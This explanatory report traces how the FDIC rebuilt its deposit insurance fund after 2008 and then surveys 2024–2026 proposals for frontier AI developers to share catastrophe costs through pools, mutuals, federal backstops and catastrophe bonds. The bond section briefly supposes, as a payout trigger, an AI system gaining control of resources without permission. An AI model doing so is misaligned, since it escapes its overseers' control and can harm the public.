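| September 2009 | 2009 to 2013 | $100 billion | About $54 billion |

The first forecast was much too low, and the last was almost twice the eventual cost. The FDIC was most pessimistic around the time the economy began to recover. This is understandable, since bank failures lag behind the economy, but the agency was therefore planning for its highest losses when banks had very little profit to pay for them.

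Fewer large banks failed after 2009. The combined assets of the banks that the FDIC sold or liquidated fell from $195.7 billion in 2009 to $96.8 billion in 2010 and $34.9 billion in 2011. Losses per dollar of assets were also lower. Excluding Washington Mutual, the failed banks of 2008 to 2013 cost the fund about 19 cents per dollar of assets, while the smaller banks that failed in 2008 had cost an estimated 29 cents. IndyMac's estimated cost, however, rose from $10.7 billion to $12.4 billion.

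The fund's balance benefited as these estimates came down. By the end of 2009, the FDIC had charged roughly $98 billion against the balance for failed and failing banks, in billions of dollars:

**41.8 in 2008 + 39.9 in January to September 2009 + about 16 in October to December 2009 = about 98**

The last amount is an estimate. The balance fell by $12.7 billion that quarter even though premiums added $3.3 billion, so losses and other net costs must have been about $16 billion.

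The final cost of $72.5 billion was about $25 billion less than the FDIC had already charged against the fund. The difference went back into the balance as the FDIC lowered its estimates over the following years. If the FDIC had known at the end of 2009 what all the failures through 2013 would cost, it would have reported a positive balance of about $4 billion instead of a shortfall.

Premiums still paid for most of the longer recovery. The old minimum was 1.15 percent of insured deposits, which were about $5.4 trillion at the end of 2009. The fund was then about $21 billion below zero, so it had to gain about $83 billion to reach the $62 billion minimum, and more as deposits grew. Lower loss estimates supplied at most 30 percent of this gain. The fund also received what was left of the fees for guaranteeing bank debt, which the FDIC had kept separate until the guarantees expired.

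### Loss sharing

The FDIC could have spent much more cash on these failures. During the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, it kept and managed a huge stock of loans from failed banks. Managing them was expensive, and private investors hesitated to buy while they expected the government to put many more on the market. The agency therefore decided after that crisis to sell such assets as quickly as possible.

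In 2008 the number of willing buyers for failed banks shrank because few banks wanted loans of uncertain value. The FDIC therefore began to offer loss sharing, promising to pay a fixed percentage of the buyer's later losses. It offered these terms in 304 of the 510 bank failures it handled from 2007 to 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and the FDIC* (2015).

Suppose a failed bank has $100 million of insured deposits and $100 million of loans, on which the FDIC expects losses of $20 million. The table compares three ways to handle the failure, in millions of dollars and before expenses.

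| | Cash from the fund on the day of failure | Final cost if the loans lose 10 | Final cost if they lose 20 | Final cost if they lose 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay depositors and keep the loans | 100 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Sell the loans with no guarantee | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sell the loans and cover 80 percent of losses | 6 | 14 | 22 | 38 |

A buyer with no guarantee demands $30 million because the loans might be worse than they look. A buyer with loss sharing bears only a fifth of the losses. It expects that share to be $4 million and accepts $6 million. The FDIC pays the other four-fifths of the losses over several years as borrowers default.

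The fund's balance falls by $22 million on the day of the failure, not just $6 million, because the FDIC also counts the payments it expects to make later. That is still less than the $30 million it would lose by selling at crisis prices. The Congressional Research Service describes this arrangement as a way to limit the fund's losses while asset prices are falling.

Under loss sharing, the fund kept most of the risk. If the loans in the example lose only $10 million, the FDIC can add $8 million back to the balance. If they lose $40 million, it has to cover another $16 million. The arrangement worked well after 2009 because the economy recovered. In a longer slump, the FDIC would have faced large bills for bank failures from years earlier.

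Loss sharing can also weaken the buyer's motive to collect. In the example, each extra dollar the buyer recovers from a struggling borrower saves it only 20 cents, and the FDIC gets the other 80. The FDIC therefore has to monitor how buyers manage the loans until the agreement ends.

When First Citizens bought most of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, the FDIC again agreed to share losses, this time on Silicon Valley Bank's commercial loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*.

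### The low point for cash

After the FDIC collected the prepaid assessments in December 2009, its month-end liquid assets never fell below $34 billion. They reached that low on August 31, 2013, more than two years after the fund's balance turned positive. The FDIC credits the prepayment and loss sharing with keeping enough cash on hand.

The prepayment made the most difference in 2010. By the end of June, ordinary quarterly bills would have brought in only about $6 billion of the $45.7 billion, so the fund had almost $40 billion more than it otherwise would have. This advantage shrank every quarter and was gone by August 2013, because banks would by then have paid the same premiums under the old schedule.

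The prepayment rule is also why cash was lowest that summer. The FDIC used any remaining prepayments to cover the premium due at the end of June 2013, then returned what was left to the banks. Banks whose prepayments had lasted that long owed no regular cash payment until the end of September.

Many banks had money left because their prepayments had included a rate increase that never took effect. The example bank that prepaid $5.63 million would have had $1.08 million left if its deposits, rate and assessment base had stayed the same. Its premium for the first quarter of 2013 would have taken $350,000 of that, and the bank would have received the other $730,000 back.

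### A higher minimum and a later deadline

The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 21, 2010, raised the minimum reserve ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent and gave the FDIC until September 30, 2020 to reach it. The previous restoration plan would have ended in 2016. The act also removed the upper limit on the fund's size and let the FDIC decide whether to pay rebates to banks, which addressed the complaint Murton had made to senators in 2009.

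The higher minimum required more money, but the extra time reduced the pressure on banks. In October 2010 the FDIC canceled the 3-basis-point increase planned for January 2011, citing the later deadline and banks' weak earnings.

The fund passed 1.15 percent of insured deposits in the second quarter of 2016. In September 2009, FDIC staff had forecast this for early 2017 with the increase in assessment rates and late 2018 without it. The fund reached that level more than two years before the later date, largely because bank failures cost much less than expected. It also met the original deadline of the end of 2016, which Congress had already replaced.

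Congress wanted large banks to pay for the rise from 1.15 to 1.35 percent. The FDIC therefore imposed a quarterly surcharge from the third quarter of 2016 on banks with at least $10 billion in assets:

**annual surcharge = 0.045% × (assessment base − $10 billion)**

The table applies this to three hypothetical banks, leaving out adjustments for banks with the same owner.

| Assessment base | Amount subject to the surcharge | Surcharge per year |
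|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $5 billion | $2.25 million |
| $100 billion | $90 billion | $40.5 million |
| $930 billion | $920 billion | $414 million |

Subtracting $10 billion kept a bank's bill from jumping when the bank grew past the threshold. Regular rates fell when the ratio passed 1.15 percent, so small banks' premiums went down while large banks began paying a new charge. If the ratio had not reached 1.35 percent by the end of 2018, large banks would have had to pay the shortfall in a single charge in March 2019.

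That was not necessary, because the ratio passed 1.35 percent in the third quarter of 2018, two years before the deadline. That November, Regulatory Report wrote that the surcharges would end and that small banks would receive an estimated $750 million in credits for the part of their regular premiums that had helped raise the ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent. The FDIC planned to deduct the credits from later premiums once the ratio was at least 1.38 percent.

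### Large banks and small banks

The new assessment base that took effect in April 2011 moved more money between large and small banks than the disputed special assessment had. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets held about 20 percent of the industry's assets but had been paying about 30 percent of premiums. Under the new base, their share of premiums fell to about 20 percent.

In late 2009, banks were paying regular premiums at a rate of about $13 billion a year. At that rate, shifting 10 percent of the total from small banks to large ones moved $1.3 billion a year, about four times the one-time shift of $330 million from the special assessment. Small banks' combined bill fell by about a third, and large banks' rose by about a seventh.

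Congress had therefore given small banks most of what they sought in 2009, when they argued for premiums based on what a bank owes rather than on its deposits alone. Premiums proportional to assets are not necessarily proportional to risk, however. The Comptroller's objection that smaller banks caused most of the fund's losses also applied to the new base, although each bank's rate still depended on its own condition.

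### What the charges meant for earnings

Banks now pay about as much in dollars as they did during the crisis, but the burden is far lighter. Premiums brought in $3.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (Gentry, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*), compared with about $3.3 billion in the last quarter of 2009.

The banking industry reported a loss of $3.7 billion in the second quarter of 2009, when banks also recorded the special assessment. It earned $80.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to FDIC (2026), $90.1 billion in the second. A charge of $3.0 billion is about 4 percent of the first-quarter earnings.

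The timing of the charges therefore mattered as much as their total. Prepaid premiums and a later deadline let banks record most of the cost after their profits had begun to recover. In early 2011, more than half of all institutions reported higher earnings than a year earlier, mainly because they set aside less for bad loans.

Banks probably passed some of the cost on to customers. A bank can respond to higher premiums by paying less interest on deposits or charging more for loans, so the amounts banks paid the FDIC do not show exactly how much came from their shareholders.

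### Careful banks and failed banks

Banks that later failed had also paid premiums, but far too little to cover their cost to the fund. At 50 basis points, the rate for the riskiest banks in early 2009, a weak bank with $1 billion in assets and an assessment base of $800 million would have paid $4 million a year. If it failed at the average loss rate of 19 cents per dollar of assets, it would have cost the fund $190 million. The premium was high enough only if the bank's chance of failing was no more than about 2 percent a year.

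For banks in poor condition, the actual risk was much greater. The FDIC listed 305 problem banks at the end of March 2009, and 140 banks failed that year. The FDIC had accepted the difference to avoid causing more failures, and healthy banks covered it.

The losses were also concentrated in certain places and types of lending. Georgia lost 87 banks, almost a quarter of those in the state, and Florida lost 70. Together, the two states accounted for about a third of all failures. Many of the smaller failed banks had lent heavily for commercial property, especially land and construction. Premium rates did not depend on where the losses occurred, so a cautious bank in Nebraska helped cover losses from lending it had no part in.

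Critics complain that the system is unfair to careful banks. A careful bank may lose business to a reckless competitor that offers easier loans or higher interest on deposits, then have to help pay that competitor's depositors years later. It can't leave the system to avoid the bill, and it had no say in how its competitor was run.

The usual reply is that surviving banks benefit when depositors at a failed bank get their money back. Otherwise, customers of healthy banks might also withdraw their savings, and a bank that has lent out most of its deposits can't return them all at once.

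The benefit does not have to be very large to justify the premiums. In late 2009, annual premiums were about $13 billion, or roughly 0.25 percent of insured deposits. Insurance was worth its price to banks as a group if it let them pay depositors a quarter of a percentage point less in interest than they would have without it. During a banking crisis, people with uninsured savings would probably want more than an extra quarter point to keep their money in a bank.

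This supports charging the industry rather than taxpayers, but it doesn't show how to divide the cost among banks. Cautious and reckless banks both benefit from depositors' confidence, but only the reckless ones put it at risk. Depositors may also have trusted the federal government more than the fund, in which case banks' premiums paid for only part of what reassured them.

Many surviving banks gained more directly, by taking over failed banks' customers. These takeovers also protected the fund's income. When a healthy bank bought a failed one, the deposits stayed in the insurance system and became part of the buyer's assessment base, so the fund could keep collecting premiums on much of the same business.

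The industry has since consolidated much further, mostly through mergers rather than failures. There were 4,205 insured institutions in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026). When the FDIC set the special assessment, it counted 4,479 small banks alone.

### A target of 2 percent

In 2010 the FDIC also studied how large the fund would have had to be to avoid a negative balance. Its staff tested different premium rates and rebates against the fund's losses from 1950 to 2010, using simulated investment income. Bankers and their trade groups had told the agency at a meeting that September that they preferred steady premiums to high charges in a crisis, so the staff looked for a combination that would keep premiums moderate and the balance positive throughout.

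They found that this would have worked only if the reserve ratio had been more than 2.25 percent before the crisis of the late 1980s and about 2 percent before the one that began in 2008 (Felton, 2025, *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*). Felton, the FDIC's director of insurance and research, noted that the ratio has never reached 2 percent.

A rough calculation for 2008 and 2009 gives a similar answer. At the end of 2007, 2 percent of insured deposits was about $86 billion, or $33 billion more than the fund had. If the fund had started with that amount, it would have ended 2009 with about $12 billion instead of minus $20.9 billion. But the actual 2009 balance included $5.5 billion from the special assessment and about $8 billion from higher regular premiums. Without those, even a fund that started with $86 billion would have ended at about minus $1 billion.

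Extra interest on the larger fund might have kept its balance just above zero. A ratio of 2 percent was therefore close to the minimum needed in that crisis, based on the losses the FDIC expected at the time.

For 2011, the FDIC set a long-term target of 2 percent for the reserve ratio, and it kept that target every year through 2026. Unlike the legal minimum, the target has no deadline. The FDIC also suspended rebates indefinitely and planned to lower premium rates in steps as the ratio passed 2 and 2.5 percent.

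### A second restoration plan

In the second quarter of 2020, the ratio fell below 1.35 percent again, this time because households and businesses put unusually large sums into insured accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bank failures cost the fund only about $172 million a year on average from 2016 to 2022, according to Felton.

The FDIC adopted another restoration plan, with a deadline of September 2028. At first it left rates unchanged, but in October 2022 it decided to raise them by 2 basis points from the start of 2023. The agency estimated that this would reduce banks' income by an average of 1.2 percent a year, according to BankBeat.

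Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. Regulators protected all their depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, under the exception for threats to the wider financial system. The law required banks to repay the resulting losses through a special assessment. They paid it over eight quarters, with the last payment due on March 30, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026).

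The five bank failures of 2023 cost the fund another $18.8 billion that the special assessment did not cover, slightly more than the fund's balance at the end of 2008. But the fund was so much larger by 2023 that it still held $121.8 billion at the end of the year.

The ratio was back above the legal minimum in June 2025, more than three years before the deadline, and the restoration plan ended that quarter. At the end of 2025, the balance was $153.9 billion and the ratio was 1.42 percent, rising to 1.48 percent by June 2026.

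### Lower premiums in 2026

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed to reduce premiums. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the changes would save banks an estimated $4 billion a year, and that FDIC chair Travis Hill justified them by the fund's recovery since 2020. The saving would be about a third of what banks pay. The proposal has several parts:

- Small banks would pay 2 basis points less, which would reverse the 2023 increase for them.
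- Large banks would pay 1 basis point less, and up to 1 more if they helped the FDIC prepare to sell them after a failure.
- The dividing line between small and large banks would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, moving 76 banks into the small category.

To earn the full extra discount, a large bank would have to show in a test that it could assemble the documents potential buyers need within 48 hours of being asked, and give the FDIC temporary access to its data. Both steps could reduce the fund's losses, since buyers tend to offer more when they know what they are buying. Silicon Valley Bank failed so quickly that the FDIC had little time to prepare a sale.

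The annual bill would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion for commercial banks that have less than $10 billion in assets and have been insured for at least five years, according to Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The Independent Community Bankers of America has long argued that small banks should pay less once the ratio reaches 1.35 percent, and repeated this in *FDIC Proposes Reducing DIF Assessments for Community Banks*. The public comment period ended on August 31.

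The banking industry was in good condition in the third quarter of 2026, although its profits fell 5.9 percent from the previous quarter. Because interest rates had risen, banks had $486 billion in unrealized losses on securities, which would reduce what they received if they had to sell the securities before they matured. The FDIC's list of problem banks had 39 names, compared with 416 in June 2009.

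On November 17, the FDIC's board approved a notice on the reserve ratio target for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026). The target in recent years has been 2 percent of insured deposits, and at the end of 2025 the fund was about $63 billion short of it. The fund had been gaining about $15 billion a year, enough to eliminate the shortfall in a little over four years. If annual premiums fell by $4 billion, closing the gap would take almost six years. Growth in deposits or another large bank failure would lengthen both periods.

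Banks can more easily afford to build up the fund now than in a crisis, which is an argument for keeping premiums where they are. The FDIC can answer that the fund would still grow under the lower rates and that the reserve ratio is already well above the legal minimum. But the ratio fell by 1.61 percentage points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009, even with the special assessment. The same fall from the June 2026 level would make the fund's balance negative again.

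## 2024 to 2026: proposals for AI developers to share the cost of a catastrophe

The FDIC could rebuild its fund because surviving banks had to keep paying into it. Since 2024, several legal scholars and insurance researchers have proposed similar obligations for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In an AI pool, these companies would together compensate the victims of a catastrophe if the responsible developer could not pay in full. Other proposals would involve the government or outside investors.

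### Damages larger than a developer's assets

An AI system might help someone spread a deadly virus or disable a power grid. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares the possible damage to the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion. A developer that owed such sums would run out of money, and its victims would bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

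This also gives a developer less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $2 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent an expected $10 billion of damage. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its own expected saving is only $500 million, less than the $2 billion it would spend.

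Insurance covers little of this gap. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Specialized AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some AI losses and exclude others, while older policies leave coverage of some losses unclear.

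### Shared residual liability

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which Friedman would estimate with a formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He likens the formula to the FDIC's risk-based premiums.

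In the hypothetical example below, a catastrophe causes $100 billion in damages. The responsible developer pays $60 billion and fails, leaving three surviving developers to pay the remaining $40 billion.

| Surviving developer | Risk score | Amount owed | Amount owed if C had halved its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $20 billion | $22.2 billion |
| B | 30 | $12 billion | $13.3 billion |
| C | 20 | $8 billion | $4.4 billion |

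Developer C saves $3.6 billion by lowering its score, and A and B pay more as a result. This gives every developer a reason to reduce whatever the formula measures.

Friedman's suggested measures reflect a developer's size more than its care. A company that tests its models more thoroughly does not use less computing power or earn less revenue as a result. The FDIC's formula included examiners' ratings of how well a bank was run, and an AI pool would need someone to make similar judgments.

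Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes the same flaw in the fees that nuclear plants paid for government protection. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could reduce its fee only by designing a smaller plant. However, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even premiums based only on crude factors such as company size and scale of deployment would discourage excessive activity.

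### The insurance model behind the proposal

Friedman modeled the plan on state insurance guaranty associations, which pay the claims of failed insurers' customers, within limits, and charge the surviving insurers.

These associations generally collect the money after an insolvency. The National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF) names this practice in the title of its model law, the *Post-Assessment Property and Liability Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2024). Some funds collect in advance, typically when their balance falls below a set level, according to an NCIGF data sheet.

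Guaranty associations divide the cost of an insolvency among insurers by size. New Jersey's law for life and health insurers, in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), bases each company's share on its premiums over the three years before the insolvency. Unlike this model, Friedman's plan makes riskier companies pay more.

State laws also limit how much an insurer has to pay a guaranty association each year. *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws* (2024), a chart from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, lists a limit of 1 percent of annual premiums in one state and 2 percent in another. If insurers in a state collected $10 billion in premiums and a failure cost $500 million, a guaranty association with a 2 percent limit could charge them $200 million a year and would need three years to collect the full amount. North Carolina's law for life and health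 insurers, *G.S. 58-62-41*, has a similar limit and lets insurers pay deferred charges under a repayment plan.

In both states in the NAIC example, insurers can recover the charge through their taxes. An insurer that pays $2 million can deduct $400,000 a year from its state premium tax for five years. If it owes enough tax to use the whole credit, it loses only the interest on the money. The state's taxpayers therefore bear most of the cost, though the surviving insurers pay it first.

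A legislature that copied this model for AI would have to decide whether to give developers the same credit. The credit would make their charges easier to afford, but would also remove most of the financial pressure meant to make them more careful.

### Would developers watch one another?

Friedman hopes that shared liability would lead developers to monitor their competitors. In the ten-developer example, a $1 trillion catastrophe would now wipe out all ten companies. The other nine developers have $450 billion at stake, so the first developer's precaution would save them an expected $4.5 billion. That is more than twice its cost, which would give them good reason to insist on it or help pay for it.

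But each of the nine would save only $500 million, so none would want to pay the $2 billion alone. They would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

Friedman suggests that developers could cooperate by sharing tools for detecting and preventing dangerous AI behavior, or by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. They could also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Because agreements among competitors can violate antitrust law, Friedman would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

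The history of deposit insurance gives only limited support to this hope. Banks have shared one another's losses for decades, but the FDIC and other regulators do most of the monitoring. A frontier developer would have more at stake than a typical bank because it would share the cost with only a few others. It would still need access to its rivals' safety information, which they may want to keep secret, and some way to make them change their practices.

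### The moral hazard objection

People may take more risks when somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. A developer might become less careful if it expected its competitors to cover the cost of a catastrophe.

Friedman's main answer is to make the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has used up its own assets, which work like an insurance deductible. In the ten-developer example, the first developer stands to lose $50 billion from its own catastrophe with or without shared liability, so sharing doesn't reduce its incentive to be careful. It gains little extra incentive, apart from the chance to lower its share of other developers' losses. Most of the improvement in safety would have to come from pressure by its competitors.

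Friedman warns that under this rule, a developer might fail just before making an important safety discovery, and less responsible companies or foreign competitors might acquire its staff and technology. Friedman therefore considers starting the shared payments earlier, for example once damages reach a fixed amount or a percentage of what the developer could pay, or letting a designated authority decide case by case.

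Any of these alternatives would revive the moral hazard, because the responsible developer could keep money that would otherwise go to victims. Friedman suggests limiting the problem by treating the other developers' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay over time. The government could also deny it grants and certain legal protections. The loans would help only if the company survived and earned enough to repay them. Exceptions for especially valuable developers would be harder to control, since the most advanced companies might come to expect a rescue.

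Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists when a developer can cause more damage than it can pay for. At present the public bears the excess. Under shared liability, other developers would bear it, and they are better placed than the public to recognize dangerous behavior and press for changes. This is a strong argument for shared liability over the current situation, but it depends on how much influence developers have over one another.

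The plan also depends on ordinary liability law. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely hold developers responsible for the harm their systems cause, their competitors have little to fear. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) goes further and argues that liability for harm is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, wants government institutions or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs. A pool could still compensate victims under such a system but would matter less as a way to make developers careful.

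### An insurer owned by the developers

Friedman would let developers choose whether to form a mutual. Cristian Trout, a researcher at an AI insurance company, centers a separate proposal on one. Developers would pay premiums in advance, based on their activity and risk, and the mutual would set safety standards and fund research that benefits all of them. Developers already share an interest in preventing accidents, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power.

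Nuclear operators have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits it with an important role in the industry's effective self-regulation. The paper also proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers, since traditional insurers are unlikely to provide most of the money needed.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would consider requiring AI developers to buy catastrophe coverage, and requiring insurers to offer it through a joint company, if developers did not voluntarily form a group to share the cost of a catastrophe. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Such a subsidiary spreads no risk to other companies and has little independence from the developer it is supposed to monitor.

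Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for rare, enormous losses. A car insurer can predict its annual claims fairly well because it has many customers whose accidents are mostly unrelated. A mutual with five or ten members might have no claims for decades and then one that exceeded all its assets. Trout supports a mutual as a means of prevention, since an insurer with a lot to lose has a strong reason to inspect its customers and demand safeguards.

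But Trout quotes the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in ways that encourage developers to reduce risks. Insurers' past practice supports both views. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, but some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the insured company to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

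### Private insurance, a pool and federal reinsurance

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would divide losses among three tiers:

1. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance.
2. A pool run by the industry would absorb recurring losses that are not catastrophic.
3. The federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against rare and extreme losses.

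Developers would pay premiums for the private insurance before a loss. They would have to meet eligibility criteria, which the government could adjust as the technology changed. Stetler drew on government programs for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crop failures and floods.

A pool for recurring losses would be easier to maintain than Friedman's, because developers could estimate each year's costs from previous years. But the government would take on the risk of a catastrophe through its reinsurance, so developers would not share that cost.

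### A government guarantee paid for in advance

Trout's 2024 proposal would give the government an even larger role. The government would promise to cover disasters that private insurers could not, and developers would be required to pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on the estimated risk and on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

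To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves. Respondents would also predict how others would answer, and would earn more for answers that turned out to be surprisingly common:

**score for an answer = log (actual share of respondents ÷ predicted share)**

Suppose 30 percent of respondents put the risk of a disaster above 1 percent, but respondents had predicted that only 15 percent would. With natural logarithms, that answer scores 0.69. The opposite answer, given by 70 percent but predicted for 85 percent, scores −0.19. The method relies on the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they can expect their honest answer to score well if most other respondents are honest too.

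Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout proposes excluding a developer's own answers when the government calculates its fee, making independent experts the vast majority of respondents, and heavily fining anyone who colludes.

Trout would use the fees to help fund safety research rather than save them for a future disaster. The government would contribute more to projects that several developers supported. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

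The plan therefore has no reserve to refill, and it does not require surviving developers to repay the government after a catastrophe. This spares them a sudden charge when they may already be in trouble, but leaves taxpayers to cover the loss. Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate people for human extinction. Only the fee and the research it pays for would help with that risk.

### A federal backstop in stages

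CSIS would have AI developers pay for a catastrophe before the government does. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. The government is the backstop after both. Operators fund the industry's layer through retrospective assessments, which they pay only after an accident.

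For AI, CSIS mentions a private layer of roughly $500 million and an industry layer in the low tens of billions of dollars. It considers the exact amounts less important than the order of payment, which gives insurers and developers a reason to prevent losses. CSIS prefers this arrangement to the federal terrorism insurance program, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would work out which losses businesses can't insure. Without this information, Congress would have to guess how large each layer should be. But a catastrophe could happen before the backstop was in place.

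Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance and decide who could declare one. CSIS points to an insurance dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers disagreed about whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in claims, and they did not settle until January 2024. A similar dispute could delay payments to victims for years.

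### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil explained in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) how developers could also get money from investors instead of from one another. Investors would buy a bond from a separate legal entity, which would hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a high annual return. If a catastrophe met the bond's conditions, the investors would lose their money, which would go toward compensation.

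Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and demand four to six times that amount as extra compensation:

**annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money invested**

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million in bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 4 percent of the damage from a disaster as costly as Katrina.

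Over ten years without a catastrophe, developers would pay investors at least as much as the bonds' maximum payout. They could build a fund of the same size by saving that money, but the bonds would provide the full amount from the start. Surviving developers would not have to pay anything more for a loss the bonds covered.

Developers that scored better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less. The index does not exist yet, though Reti and Weil think it could build on existing safety evaluations. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond investors could judge the risk well, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. The bonds would still need the safety standards and audits that ordinary insurance depends on.

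The conditions for a payout would also be hard to write. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm done. A payout based on losses across the industry would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to prevent losses.

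### When the money would arrive

The table compares how the proposals would pay for a catastrophe. It omits Stetler's pool, which would cover only smaller losses.

| Proposal | When developers pay | Who pays after a catastrophe | Payment period | Who lends in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's shared liability | After the loss | Surviving developers | No schedule proposed in the article | No lender named in the article |
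| Trout's mutual | Before, through premiums | The mutual, which members would presumably refill | Not specified | Not specified |
| Trout's government guarantee | Before, through fees on training | The government | No repayment by developers | The government pays directly |
| CSIS's backstop | Insurance premiums before, assessments after | Insurers, then developers, then the government | Not specified | Not specified |
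| Catastrophe bonds | Before, through annual payments | Investors, from money already set aside | None needed for the first payout | None needed for the first payout |

Plans that collect money after the loss lack a lender, which is a serious gap. If the surviving developers in Friedman's example paid their $40 billion in five equal annual installments, they would provide only $8 billion in the first year. Somebody would have to lend the other $32 billion, or victims would wait up to four more years. The FDIC had cash, prepaid premiums and a Treasury credit line to cover such delays. An AI pool without anything comparable might have to demand the full amount at once, and some developers might be unable to pay.

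Bonds avoid this problem only once, because a payout would use up the investors' money and developers would have to sell new bonds to restore their protection. Reti and Weil do not discuss how developers would do this. They expect a major AI catastrophe to push down the value of AI companies, which would probably make investors demand much higher returns on new bonds.

Friedman's plan could work alongside advance funding. Friedman notes in a shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), that commercial insurance for AI catastrophes would simply raise the level of damages at which shared liability began. Bonds could also raise that level.

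### Bills and laws in 2026

No AI pool of this kind appears to have become law. The main American AI bills and laws that CSIS describes, up to about August 2026, cover other matters. Illinois requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and both Illinois and New York require outside audits. Connecticut will license private organizations to verify the safety of AI systems in a voluntary trial that starts in July 2027.

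The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The audits could help a future pool set risk-based charges, but would not raise money for victims.

China is working with state-controlled insurers to build a national risk-reserve system for AI insurance. CSIS presents it mainly as a way to help businesses adopt AI, rather than as a duty for AI developers to pay for one another's catastrophes.

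Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would change who is liable. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would allow joint and several liability among the companies that develop and supply an AI product. A victim could then collect the full award from any company that a court held liable, even if another had gone bankrupt.

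Joint liability of this kind spreads the cost among companies involved with the same product. Friedman's plan would also charge competitors that had nothing to do with that product. The model bills could make his plan more effective, because competitors would owe money only after the responsible developer was found liable.

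## Whether surviving AI developers could rebuild a depleted pool

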